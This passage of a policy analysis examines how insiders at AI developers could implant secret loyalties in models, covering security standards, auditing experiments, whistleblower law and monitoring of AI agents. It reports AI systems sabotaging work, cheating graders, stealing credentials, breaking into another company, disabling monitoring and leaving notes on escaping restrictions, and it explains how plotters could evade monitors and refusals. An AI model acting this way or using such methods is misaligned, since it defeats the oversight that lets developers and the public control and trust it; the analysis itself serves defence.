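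Recruitment may also be easier than it sounds. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that a recruiter can pretend to be someone else and misrepresent his goals. An employee who thinks the company is too secretive might help a supposed campaigner for transparency. Someone who wants AI to progress more slowly might help with what looks like a plan to delay it. The recruiter could tell Ana and Ben different stories, and if Ben waived a check without knowing about the loyalty, he would be an unwitting helper. The rule would still force the recruiter to deceive a second person, but it would not raise the minimum number.

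RAND describes other methods that break independence. A state can train agents before they apply for jobs and place them where it wants them. A recruiter can also persuade someone to commit a minor breach of the rules, then threaten to report it unless she does more. That threat could turn a reviewer who approved one batch without reading it into a knowing participant the next time.

A more ordinary problem is that Ben might approve a harmful batch without being compromised. If he and Ana both report to Emil, Emil can tell them both that the batch is urgent. And if Ben approves 50 harmless batches a week, he may stop reading them closely. The calculation that assumes independence would be more realistic if reviewers had different managers and enough time.

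### What the security standards cover

Most thinking about insiders at AI companies began with theft. RAND's 2024 report, based largely on interviews with 32 experts, covers only the theft, copying or imitation of model weights and explicitly leaves the integrity of models to others. It defines five security levels, which developers and researchers still use as a common scale:

- Security Level 1 (SL1) protects against amateurs.
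- SL2 adds established good practice but does not yet address insiders.
- SL3 is likely to stop criminal groups and malicious insiders.
- SL4 is likely to stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Multi-party authorisation and an insider threat programme first appear at SL3. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity, background checks on investors and others with influence, and a security team that can refuse compromises other parts of the company want. RAND judged that no developer could yet achieve SL5.

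The experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could be secure only if the company cut that number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. To ease this dilemma, RAND suggests software that lets people work with the weights but makes copying them difficult. To guard against tampering, a company would need to limit what people can change through the software, which is a separate design problem.

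Banerjee and Aarne propose adding protections against tampering to SL3, SL4 and SL5 instead of creating a separate standard. They would begin with SL3, which they describe as protection against insiders and teams of roughly ten professionals with up to $1 million. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national security programme, also extends the goal of SL5 beyond preventing theft to preventing malicious modification and sabotage.

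The draft by Thiergart and colleagues, published in March 2026, goes furthest in turning this into specific controls. It lists integrity among its objectives and notes that attackers could poison a model through its inputs. Outside data would stay in a separate staging area until it passed automated screening, and people would review at least a sample of what the screening flagged. The draft would sort employees into five levels of sensitivity. Any two-person operation on the weights would have to include at least one person from the highest level, and two authorised people would have to be in the secure areas at all times.

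The draft still leaves gaps that matter for secret loyalties. It acknowledges that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The staging rules apply to data from outside, so they may not cover examples that Ana writes inside the secure network. Developers also choose which operations need two people, with an emphasis on the most sensitive models and the keys that protect them. A developer could apply that control faithfully and still let one person change a dataset.

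Vetting also has limits. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that companies recheck people in the most sensitive jobs every 13 months and interview their references. But they doubt that a private company can vet people well enough against the most capable states without government help, which is one reason they give for requiring two people.

### What developers say and what outsiders can verify

The leading developers' public commitments mostly concern access to weights. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that more than one party had to approve access to storage holding its research models' weights. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that two people had to authorise access to its weights, as part of the protections it calls ASL-3. Its policy at the time did not require those protections to stop sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security levels based on RAND's,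 with stricter levels for models with more dangerous abilities. None of these commitments specifically requires two people to approve a change to post-training data, and companies often revise such policies.

Security chiefs have also helped to write stricter standards. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former Google DeepMind security chief for contributing to their draft, but state that this doesn't imply endorsement of everything in it. The draft doesn't bind any of the companies.

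There is much less evidence about what developers do in practice. The speaker in the talk *Security* estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few very advanced ones starting on SL4. This was a personal estimate, and the speaker said that nobody had stated it publicly. If the estimate is right, many companies had not finished the level at which insiders first become part of the threat. RAND is similarly cautious in its 2026 report on algorithmic insights, writing that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels.

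The few publicly known cases are not reassuring. Someone circumvented the review of Grok's system prompt, and changes to OpenAI's internal tools reportedly went unchecked, though neither case involved training data or weights. A written rule is weak evidence that a plot would need two people unless someone independent has tried to get around the rule and failed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend government-led exercises of this kind, in which specialists with various levels of inside access try to subvert a model on separate test systems.

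### What the rules cost

The usual explanation for slow adoption is lost productivity. Banerjee expects a "non-negligible productivity tax" and considers the controls moderately hard to build, though he thinks most need little new research. Banerjee and Aarne say this friction prevents companies from adopting many of the controls. RAND's interviewees included 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. Among all the interviewees, the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would significantly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Estimates of the harm varied widely.

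None of these sources estimates the burden of extra approvals, but a rough calculation shows where it would fall. Suppose a developer makes 200 changes a week to its post-training data and a proper review takes half an hour. Having a second person review every change would take 100 hours a week, or two and a half full-time jobs. If the company releases one model a month and a second approver spends two days on it, that takes about four hours a week. In either case, the reviewers' wages would be trivial for a frontier developer. Delay is the larger burden, since researchers who now start an experiment within minutes might have to wait until the next day.

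A developer could avoid much of that delay by exempting small experiments and applying the rule only to data and weights that will go into a released model. It would then have to make sure that nothing from an experiment reached the released model without a review. Requiring a second signature only at release would cause even less delay, but the release approver would have to find a loyalty in the finished model that a data reviewer might have seen in the training examples.

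## Who would notice, and whether they would keep quiet

Reviewers and release approvers check changes as part of their job, but other people at a developer may come across a change by accident. A researcher might open Ana's batch while tracing an unrelated bug, or a tester might get an odd answer from the finished model. Estimates of how many people a plot needs often count everyone in such a position, without separating how many would come across evidence from how many of those would understand it.

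Suppose 40 colleagues see some trace of Ana's work, and each has a 5% chance of realising what it is. On average two of them will, but Ana can't recruit those two in advance because she doesn't know who they will be. They are a risk to the plan and not members of it. If K people see evidence, each understands it with probability u, and anyone who understands it reports it with probability q, the chance that nobody reports it is

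(1 − uq)^K,

provided that they act independently. With K = 40, u = 5% and q = 50%, that is about 36%. Ana only has to bring in a colleague beforehand if he is practically certain to understand, as Ben is when he reads every example. Ben then belongs to the set S in the formula for the minimum number, and the others do not.

### How often auditors find a hidden goal

No one seems to have measured u for ordinary employees. The closest evidence comes from auditing exercises, in which researchers give a model a hidden goal and ask others to find it. Auditors should be more likely to find a hidden goal than colleagues busy with other work, because they know there may be one.

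In the best-known exercise, which Anthropic ran in 2025, four teams investigated a model without knowing that Anthropic had trained it to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three teams found this hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) attributes the difference to access to the weights and training data.

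In January 2026 Anthropic tested the audit it runs before releasing a model (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). Researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's own work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and one researcher had two hours to study the results. He correctly identified which of the five models were saboteurs, and put the chance that each saboteur was working against the company above 97%. This is encouraging, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and some of them deleted files or openly stated their goal.

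Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the task harder in *AuditBench* by building 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours and training them not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and 58% with the best additional tool. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the group of models easiest to audit and 22.2% for the hardest group. A stronger investigator might do better, but ten guesses is generous.

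One of the 14 behaviours was a secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. Some versions learned it from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. That total is about a tenth of the 60,000 conversations Lamerton and Roger used for their narrow loyalty, which is a further sign that an implanter needs fewer than 60,000. The comparison is rough, because slanting policy discussions differs from encouraging extremists, and the pro-Russia models needed further training before they stopped confessing.

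The most worrying result came in autumn 2026 from Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Anthropic's Opus. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained it on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and in simulated security tests it stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. But it behaved well when nothing in a test looked like a grader, and the team found it very hard to tell from normal behavioural evaluations that anything was wrong. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as evidence that standard evaluations can no longer reliably separate production models from deliberately misaligned ones.

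That reading is fair as long as it keeps the word "standard". The team did expose Hacker-Opus, by simulating real incidents in which other AI agents had attacked outside systems. Those incidents showed them which situations to build, and a tester looking for an unknown loyalty has no such incidents to work from. Hacker-Opus has no principal, so it is not secretly loyal, but it passed the tests that a secretly loyal model would have to pass.

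### Evidence that nobody understood

Several of these failures happened after a person or an automated system had already seen the evidence. In the January exercise, the automated auditor alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but that information was lost in the overall report, which averaged thousands of transcripts from models that all behaved erratically on occasion. The human auditor succeeded because he read the worst transcripts himself.

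Sheshadri and colleagues saw the same thing with their investigator. One model became more excitable as a conversation went on, and the investigator concluded that the model was a flatterer, even though the summaries it had described the growing excitability. Checking a hypothesis was much easier than thinking of the right one.

People do not seem to be much better at this. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which 25 human auditors had complete research records, AI assistance and 90 minutes per case. They barely beat chance at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones, and they fully diagnosed only 17% of the planted flaws. False alarms were also common. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if one project in a hundred were sabotaged and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 2%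 of the auditors' accusations would be correct.

This matters for colleagues as much as for auditors. A suspicious employee at a company where nearly all suspicions are wrong will find it hard to get anyone's attention, and may well dismiss her own suspicion before she raises it. But the auditors were looking for flawed research, and some poisoned training data is far easier to recognise. Anyone who read Lamerton and Roger's conversations would have known that something was badly wrong. So u could be close to one for a blatant batch of poisoned data and close to zero for a subtle one.

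### Why access to data and weights matters

An auditor who can only question a model has to find a question that makes it act on the loyalty. If the loyalty is narrow, the auditor has to guess the condition that triggers it, the principal it serves, or both. The audits in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found almost nothing without a hint about either.

An auditor who has the training data has much less to guess, because whatever taught the model its loyalty must be somewhere in that data. Even if she doesn't know what triggers the behaviour, she can search for odd examples and then test the model on the situations they describe. With the weights, she can examine what happens inside the model as it answers and compare the finished version with earlier checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne treat auditing the data and auditing the model as separate defences. A developer needs both,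 because poisoned data can look harmless and leaves no obvious trace in the model.

Access to the weights alone has not helped auditors much. In *AuditBench*, tools that looked inside the models raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on those most strongly trained against confessing, apparently because the tools gave the investigator false leads. The best tools worked entirely from outside the model, by generating many varied prompts. None of the tools searched the training data, so the study does not show how much the data would have helped.

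Goyal and colleagues found that the value of seeing inside a model depends on what the auditor wants to know. Their simulated auditors gained more from extra queries and computing power than from inside access when measuring unfair treatment of two groups. Inside access was decisive when the auditor wanted to know whether the developer had passed on the model's real response or substituted the model's response to something else. This experiment used 1,500 very small models, so the numbers may not carry over to frontier systems. But auditors do face this problem when the suspect is an executive of the company they are auditing, since the executive may control what they see.

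Outside auditors rarely get such access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. On those terms, Farah, the outside auditor in the hypothetical company with four gates, would add little to the number of insiders needed.

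### Contests between poisoners and defenders

Forethought has proposed a way to measure some of this. A red team trains a model on poisoned data, and a blue team tries to detect or remove the poison. The red team wins if its model escapes detection and then misbehaves in use. The organisers hold one side's methods fixed while the other side improves, then switch which side is fixed. They also give the losing side more resources until the result changes.

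The contests would run under three levels of security, which Forethought calls Plans A, B and C.

| | Audits of the finished model | Nobody can swap the deployed model | Tamper-proof record of all training data | Suggested share of new research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes | about 40% |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No | about 55% |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No | about 5% |

Forethought suspects that frontier companies are currently at Plan C, where detection research can do little because an insider could deploy a model that nobody had audited. Under Plan A, it expects the blue team to have a strong advantage. The blue team could filter the data before training and then use the saved copy to decide what to test in the finished model, and anything an attacker added would be in the record. Forethought thinks that without that record, audits will eventually fail to protect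 reliably, though it calls the whole note rough and is not very confident in it.

Each contest would measure how often the defenders catch a given attack, how many false alarms they raise, how much their methods cost and how much ability, if any, the model loses. Repeating the contests with more capable models would show when the dangerous kinds of loyalty become feasible. Forethought guessed in January 2026 that an outside audit could probably catch a secret loyalty in then-current models. Later results with narrow loyalties make that guess look too optimistic, which is a good reason to run the contests.

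Forethought wants to know how much it helps an attacker to practise against the defenders' own methods, and the answer would directly affect the number of insiders needed. If it helps a great deal, a developer could keep the details of its audits within a small team, and Ana would then need someone from that team. If it hardly helps, keeping the details secret would gain the company nothing and leave fewer people who might notice the plot.

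The contests would not show whether an ordinary colleague would notice anything, because the blue team consists of specialists who know that an attack may be under way. A developer could test this more directly by slipping marked, harmless examples that look like poison into routine batches and counting how many reviewers report them. That would give a measured value for u in the jobs where it matters.

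### The arithmetic of silence

People who understand the plot must also keep it to themselves. Suppose each of N people has a probability p of revealing the secret in any one year, by confessing, boasting or leaving a document on a printer. One person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p. If everyone acts independently and the risk never changes, the secret survives t years with probability

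(1 − p)^(Nt).

Over three years, this gives the following chances. The values of 1% and 5% are illustrations.

| People who know | p = 0.025% a year | p = 1% a year | p = 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 94% | 74% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 89% | 54% |
| 10 | 99% | 74% | 21% |
| 50 | 96% | 22% | 0.05% |

If each person has a 1% chance per year of exposing the plot, two plotters are unlikely to give each other away, while a group of fifty will probably be exposed. The risk depends as much on how long the secret must last as on how many people know it. If it only has to last three months, until a loyal model is deployed and can't be recalled, fifty people would have an 88% chance of keeping it. But people who leave the company still know the secret, so turnover tends to enlarge the group that could reveal it.

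The outcome depends almost entirely on p. The best-known attempt to estimate it is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) by the physicist David Robert Grimes, who wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would have come out long ago. He examined three real secrets that had been exposed: the US National Security Agency's surveillance programme PRISM; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated; and flawed forensic work at the FBI. For each, he used the number of people involved and the years until exposure to calculate the p that would have given a 50% chance of exposure by then.

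| Case | People assumed | Years | Resulting p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

Grimes used his lowest figure, which favours the conspirators, and still found that a moon-landing hoax involving 411,000 people would probably have failed within four years. Small groups are much more likely to keep a secret. Even at his highest figure (the first column of the table of survival chances), fifty people would have a 96% chance of keeping one for three years. The 1% used for illustration is about 40 times his highest figure and 2,400 times his lowest.

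There are good reasons to distrust these estimates. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are roughly the agency's entire staff, most of whom would have known nothing about the programme. If only 300 had known, p would be a hundred times as high. The Tuskegee study was hardly a secret in the usual sense, since its doctors published results in medical journals for decades. Grimes also had only three cases, all of which came to light. Secrets that people are still keeping can't enter such a sample, so p looks too high. These errors push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

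The mathematics had problems as well. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed equations that were wrong whenever the number of conspirators changed over time, as it does when they die or retire. He said that the paper's conclusions stood, because they assumed a constant number. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, restates the corrected model. For a constant group, the secret survives with probability

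exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N]).

For two people, this formula agrees with the simpler one. For fifty people, each with a 1% chance of leaking per year, it gives a 31% chance that the secret lasts three years, instead of 22%. The results differ because the bracket is a probability, which can't exceed one, but this formula uses it as a rate. Even a secret shared by everyone on earth would then have a 37% chance of lasting a year. This flaw makes no practical difference for a handful of plotters.

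Neither formula accounts for people influencing one another. One defection can set off others, and a frightened group may keep a secret better than its members would on their own. In a group of two, if one person talks, the other knows who it was.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's emissions fraud is a better comparison for a secret loyalty than any of Grimes's cases, because employees hid unwanted behaviour in a product that passed its official tests. In 2006 engineers began work on software that recognised when a diesel car was being tested in a laboratory, turned its pollution controls fully on for the test, and turned them down on the road. The company eventually put such software into about 11 million cars.

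How many people knew about the fraud is still disputed. The head of Volkswagen's American business told Congress in October 2015 that "a couple of software engineers" were responsible. US prosecutors later found that about 40 employees at Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi had destroyed documents when the fraud was about to be exposed, though some of them may have learned of it only then.

No insider exposed it in the first eight years. If 40 people had known throughout, and each had a 1% chance per year of talking, the chance of the secret lasting that long would have been only 4%. With ten people, it would have been 45%. The case therefore suggests either that the circle was small or that p was below 1%, but doesn't show which. It is also consistent with Grimes's much lower values. Because people joined over the years, assuming that all 40 had to stay silent for the full eight years overstates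 the risk of exposure.

The fraud was exposed from outside, after the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads. In May 2014 they reported that two Volkswagen models emitted between 5 and 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. According to US prosecutors, an employee told regulators the truth in August 2015, against his managers' instructions. Volkswagen admitted the fraud the following month. The employee's decision is a reminder that p rises steeply once outsiders are asking the right questions and silence starts to look riskier than speaking up.

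A secretly loyal model would face outside testers too, and far more of them than a car does. Users noticed Grok searching for Elon Musk's opinions within days of its release. But testers can measure a car's emissions against a legal limit without suspecting a particular plot, and no comparable test exists for loyalty. The Volkswagen software also had to allow excess emissions on nearly every journey, whereas a narrow loyalty might affect only one conversation in a million.

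### What whistleblower law changes

A colleague who understands what she has seen may still say nothing because she fears for her job. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, is meant to reduce that fear. Developers may not punish or gag a covered employee who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has broken the law itself. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and inform the company's directors and officers, except any whom the report accuses.

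The protection has gaps when it comes to secret loyalties. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Dora, who tests models, would probably qualify, but Chidi, who launches training runs, might not, and a data vendor's annotators would not. The law also defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a few listed causes. An employee who found that a model favoured a mining company would struggle to show that she reasonably feared such a catastrophe.

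California separately protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a breach of the law. This protection is less useful here because it is unsettled whether an insider breaks the law by using access the company gave him to subvert a model. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects contractors and former staff, but most people with access to American developers' training runs don't work in Europe.

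The company may have no duty to disclose a secret loyalty either. Goyal and colleagues point out that SB 53 did not require the Hugging Face breach to be reported, because the law covers only a narrow class of incidents. A developer that discovered a loyalty before it had hurt anyone might be free to remove it quietly.

These laws raise q, the chance that someone who understands the evidence will report it, but not u, the chance that someone who sees the evidence will understand it. If 40 people see the evidence, with u at 5% and q at 50%, the plot has a 36% chance of going unreported. Raising q to 80% lowers that chance to about 20%, while leaving q at 50% and doubling u to 10% lowers it to 13%. A developer that wants witnesses would therefore gain at least as much from giving its staff time to read the training data as from promising not to punish them for reporting.

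### Whether silence enlarges the group

A colleague adds to the minimum number of insiders only if he is practically certain to understand the plan, because Ana then has to recruit him or find another route. A colleague who only might understand it doesn't change the minimum, but he makes the plot more likely to fail. Trained auditors often miss what they are looking for even with the records in front of them, so most developers probably have few employees who are practically certain to understand, unless the poisoned data is blatant or the company has assigned someone to read it closely.

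Among people already in the plot, a smaller group is only slightly more likely to keep the secret. If each member has a 1% chance per year of exposing it, going from two members to four lowers the chance of lasting three years from 94% to 89%. Asking people to join is much more dangerous. If half of the people Ana approached would refuse and report her, she would have a one in eight chance of recruiting three accomplices without being reported. She therefore has a strong reason to prefer a method in which her colleagues help without knowing it.

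## What changes when AI systems do the training work

A plotter like Ana has to fool the colleagues who help her unwittingly, and any of them might discover the plot. AI agents could take over much of their work, since they can prepare data, write code and run experiments from written instructions. Agents don't count towards the minimum number of insiders, which includes only people. If agents did everything that Ben, Chidi and Dora now do in the hypothetical team, whoever directed the agents might need nobody else.

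### From an obedient workforce to a secret loyalty

In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar judged in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. Training a model to deceive took a lot of technical work, and the resulting deception was basic and easy to discover. They expected this to change once AI systems could do AI research. A chief executive with sole access to the best systems could then have them do all the work of implanting a loyalty. If the company had also replaced most of its developers with AI, few people would be left to notice.

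To implant a secret loyalty, the executive would need only a model that openly obeyed him. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers argue successfully that these would harm productivity. Implanting a loyalty may not be illegal, so the system would later do it if the executive ordered it to. The next generation of models would then be secretly loyal to him and could pass the loyalty on, until loyal models reached the government and the army. The army might test the models thoroughly before buying them, but by then the company's own loyal systems could have put a great deal of effort into helping them pass.

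Banerjee reached a similar conclusion in 2026 by asking when an attacker would choose to act. He thinks a loyal model first becomes capable of catastrophic harm when it can train its successors, so an attacker will probably wait until then. He expects the attacker to direct the company's internal AI researcher to do the technical work. He worries most about executives and technical leads, partly because AI will replace them last. He also expects several states to have covert access to insiders at the leading companies by then.

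The 2025 judgement now looks too reassuring about narrow loyalties, since Lamerton and Roger have built one that auditors' questions barely exposed. It still seems right about the broad loyalties that a coup would probably require. Automation could reduce the number of insiders to one, as Davidson and his co-authors argue, only if agents can do the work and comply when asked, no one independent is watching, and the loyalty carries over to later models.

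### What agents already do

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, collected the leading developers' own figures in November 2026. They use "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research to AI agents.

| Measure | Developer | Self-reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Anthropic | over 90% (November 2026) |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Anthropic | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February |
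| Share in which Claude at least "collaborates" | Anthropic | over 90% |
| Agents doing research and engineering at any one time | Anthropic | about 30,000 (August 2026) |
| Agent workdays per human workday in the research organisation | OpenAI | 5.7 (November 2026) |

Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. METR, which measures AI systems' abilities, made the most extensive independent assessment so far, at Anthropic. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the published version redacts most of the decisive evidence. Both developers also sell coding agents, so they have a commercial reason to present them as productive.

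The figures also show less autonomy than they seem to. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of the work from a general request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. It "collaborates" when it does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic says Claude does not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. But an average could hide a line of research in which agents lead every step, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report such cases separately.

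Agents can probably already do most of the work of implanting a narrow loyalty. Language models wrote all of Lamerton and Roger's 60,000 training conversations, and a coding agent came up with the core idea for Microsoft's edit of fewer than ten neurons. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on a test of reproducing research results, and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. It also cites METR's finding that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours.

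Building a broad loyalty is a harder research problem than reproducing a published result, where an agent can check its answer against a known one. The agent would have to find out, without a reliable test, whether the model would serve its principal in situations nobody had thought of. No result yet shows that agents can do this. But the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and the companies expect to hand off the whole research process to AI in 2027 or 2028. A developer planning its controls now should assume that agents will soon have the necessary skill.

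### Refusing the instruction

An engineer who understands what an executive is asking for can refuse. Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to do the same when asked to implant a secret loyalty or bypass security. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic applies the same idea to seizures of power in general, asking Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have traditionally needed. If that training worked on every model an executive could use, automation would not remove the check that human helpers provide.

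However, developers also keep helpful-only models, which lack the usual refusals, so an insider with access to one wouldn't have to get around them. Researchers need these models to measure what a model could do if someone misused it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that versions without guardrails took part in the July 2026 test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

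Forethought suggests that a company could limit this access by making helpful-only models available only through an interface that records their use, requiring several people's permission, or not training such models at all. Each would help, but fine-tuning can also remove refusals from an ordinary model, and technical staff fine-tune models constantly. The coup report acknowledges this gap and calls for more research on it.

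Even a model with its refusals intact would have to tell a plot from legitimate research. To test auditing tools, Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained models to favour Russia's interests. An agent that refused all such requests would have blocked work that helps to catch secret loyalties. Forethought proposes letting agents help with this kind of research while recording it, then comparing the records with each person's official duties. Alternatively, the agent could refuse until several named people had approved the project, with more approvals required for projects that use more computing power. Requiring approvals raises the minimum number of insiders a plot needs if the approvers would recognise the plot.

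A plotter can also ask an agent many times, which would be far too dangerous with colleagues. If a model complies with 1% of such requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tried 200 times would have an 87% chance of at least one success. A 99% refusal rate is therefore poor protection if nobody hears about the refusals.

The result changes if refusals have consequences. Let c be the chance that the model complies with a request and a the chance that a refusal reaches someone who acts on it. A plotter who keeps trying until he succeeds or is caught will succeed with probability

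c / (c + (1 − c)a).

With c at 1%, the plotter's chance is about 50% if one refusal in a hundred reaches such a person, and about 9% if one in ten does. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because copies of one model tend to answer alike and a plotter would learn from each refusal. Even so, a developer whose models already have a high refusal rate may gain more from reporting refusals than from raising the rate further. Forethought similarly recommends that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Legitimate research would also set off many of these alerts, so someone would need time to examine them.

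### Who watches the agents

People at the leading AI companies now read very little of what agents do there, according to the companies' own figures. Anthropic's automated monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week. After further filtering and summarising by AI, people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that this is at most 0.0001% of all transcripts on the monitored platform. OpenAI's figures imply that people review 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding sessions.

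If a plot produced 200 flagged transcripts and people chose which transcripts to read at random, there would be about a 10% chance that they read at least one of the 200. The choice isn't random, and a good filter would put the worst transcripts first. But Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the summarising or the human review, and in its own auditing exercise of January 2026, accurate summaries of sabotage got lost in the overall report.

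Commercial pressure discourages companies from having people review more code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the constraint on Anthropic's work. The company has also said that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. A manager who wants faster research will first look for ways to reduce that waiting time.

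Banerjee proposes monitoring the people instead of the agents, because someone has to tell the agents to implant the loyalty. He argues that this instruction must be in something close to ordinary language and specific enough to direct the work, and that its author probably couldn't disguise it easily. What people type to start and steer a project should also take far less time to read than what the agents write. When OpenAI used around 10,000 agents on a famous mathematics problem, they generated 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need about 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through them.

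This is the most promising of Banerjee's proposed defences, because it doesn't depend on understanding systems that may be cleverer than their auditors. It is weaker against people with a plausible reason to give such instructions. A researcher who builds disloyal models to test auditing tools writes messages much like a plotter's. The only difference may be what happens to the model afterwards, so reviewers would have to track the model as well as read the request.

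The method also fails if the plotter controls the monitoring. Forethought warns that a chief executive could demand unmonitored access on the grounds of productivity or legal risk, and that employees would find this hard to prevent. The instruction would then never enter the records. If the executive can't switch the monitoring off, the number of people he needs depends on who receives the alerts. He needs one more person if they go to someone who reports to the board and would understand the message, but nobody extra if they go to an AI monitor whose instructions he can change.

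Current monitoring has gaps even without a hostile executive. Anthropic's published assessment covers only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI says it monitors most settings, not all. Anthropic acknowledges "simple ways to disable monitoring", and OpenAI's agents have started other agents with the monitoring turned off. Monitoring does sometimes catch agents that nobody at the company is trying to hide. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitor flagged one within 15 minutes for contacting an outside chatbot. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but stopping the run took two and a half hours.

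Pistillo and colleagues propose a test in which a company would plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, throughout its agents' work and count how many got past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Airport security in the United States similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. To measure the risk from insiders, the company should also plant suspicious instructions from an executive's account. If the system flags a junior engineer's request but not the same request from the chief scientist, the minimum number of insiders needed to implant a secret loyalty is still one.

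People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, but their judgement isn't necessarily independent. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86% of people's choices matched the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. The figure includes any who would have chosen that option anyway, but it is a reason to doubt that people who approve a decision have made it themselves. Someone who approves a model because of an agent's misleading test report is an unwitting helper and doesn't add to the number of insiders needed.

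These decisions stay mostly with chief executives, chief scientists, senior safety officers and committees. Automation therefore first removes the junior staff who might witness an attempt to implant a loyalty, and leaves authority with the group Banerjee fears most.

### Passing the loyalty on

If later models didn't inherit a loyalty, an executive would have to implant it again in each one and risk discovery every time. If they did inherit it, he would have to implant it only once, and loyal models could keep serving him after he left the company.

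A loyalty could carry over from one model to the next in several ways. If the developer builds the next version by training the current model further, the new version starts with the loyalty already in its weights. The experiments on backdoors apply here, though their results differ on how much survives further training. If the developer trains a new model on text from the old one, the loyalty might pass through that text by subliminal learning, though researchers have seen this only with much simpler traits. A loyal agent working on its successor could also deliberately corrupt the training, which is the case Davidson and his co-authors have in mind.

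To corrupt its successor deliberately, a model would have to treat the successor's training as a chance to help the principal, do the technical work and avoid detection. A narrow loyalty wouldn't lead to this unless the implanter had chosen corrupting successors as the fixed harmful behaviour. A broad loyalty might, but researchers haven't yet built any to study.

There is some evidence that models might try to influence their successors. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's restrictions. The notes served no human principal, and they were text that a person could find and delete rather than a change to another model's weights, so they are not an example of an inherited loyalty.

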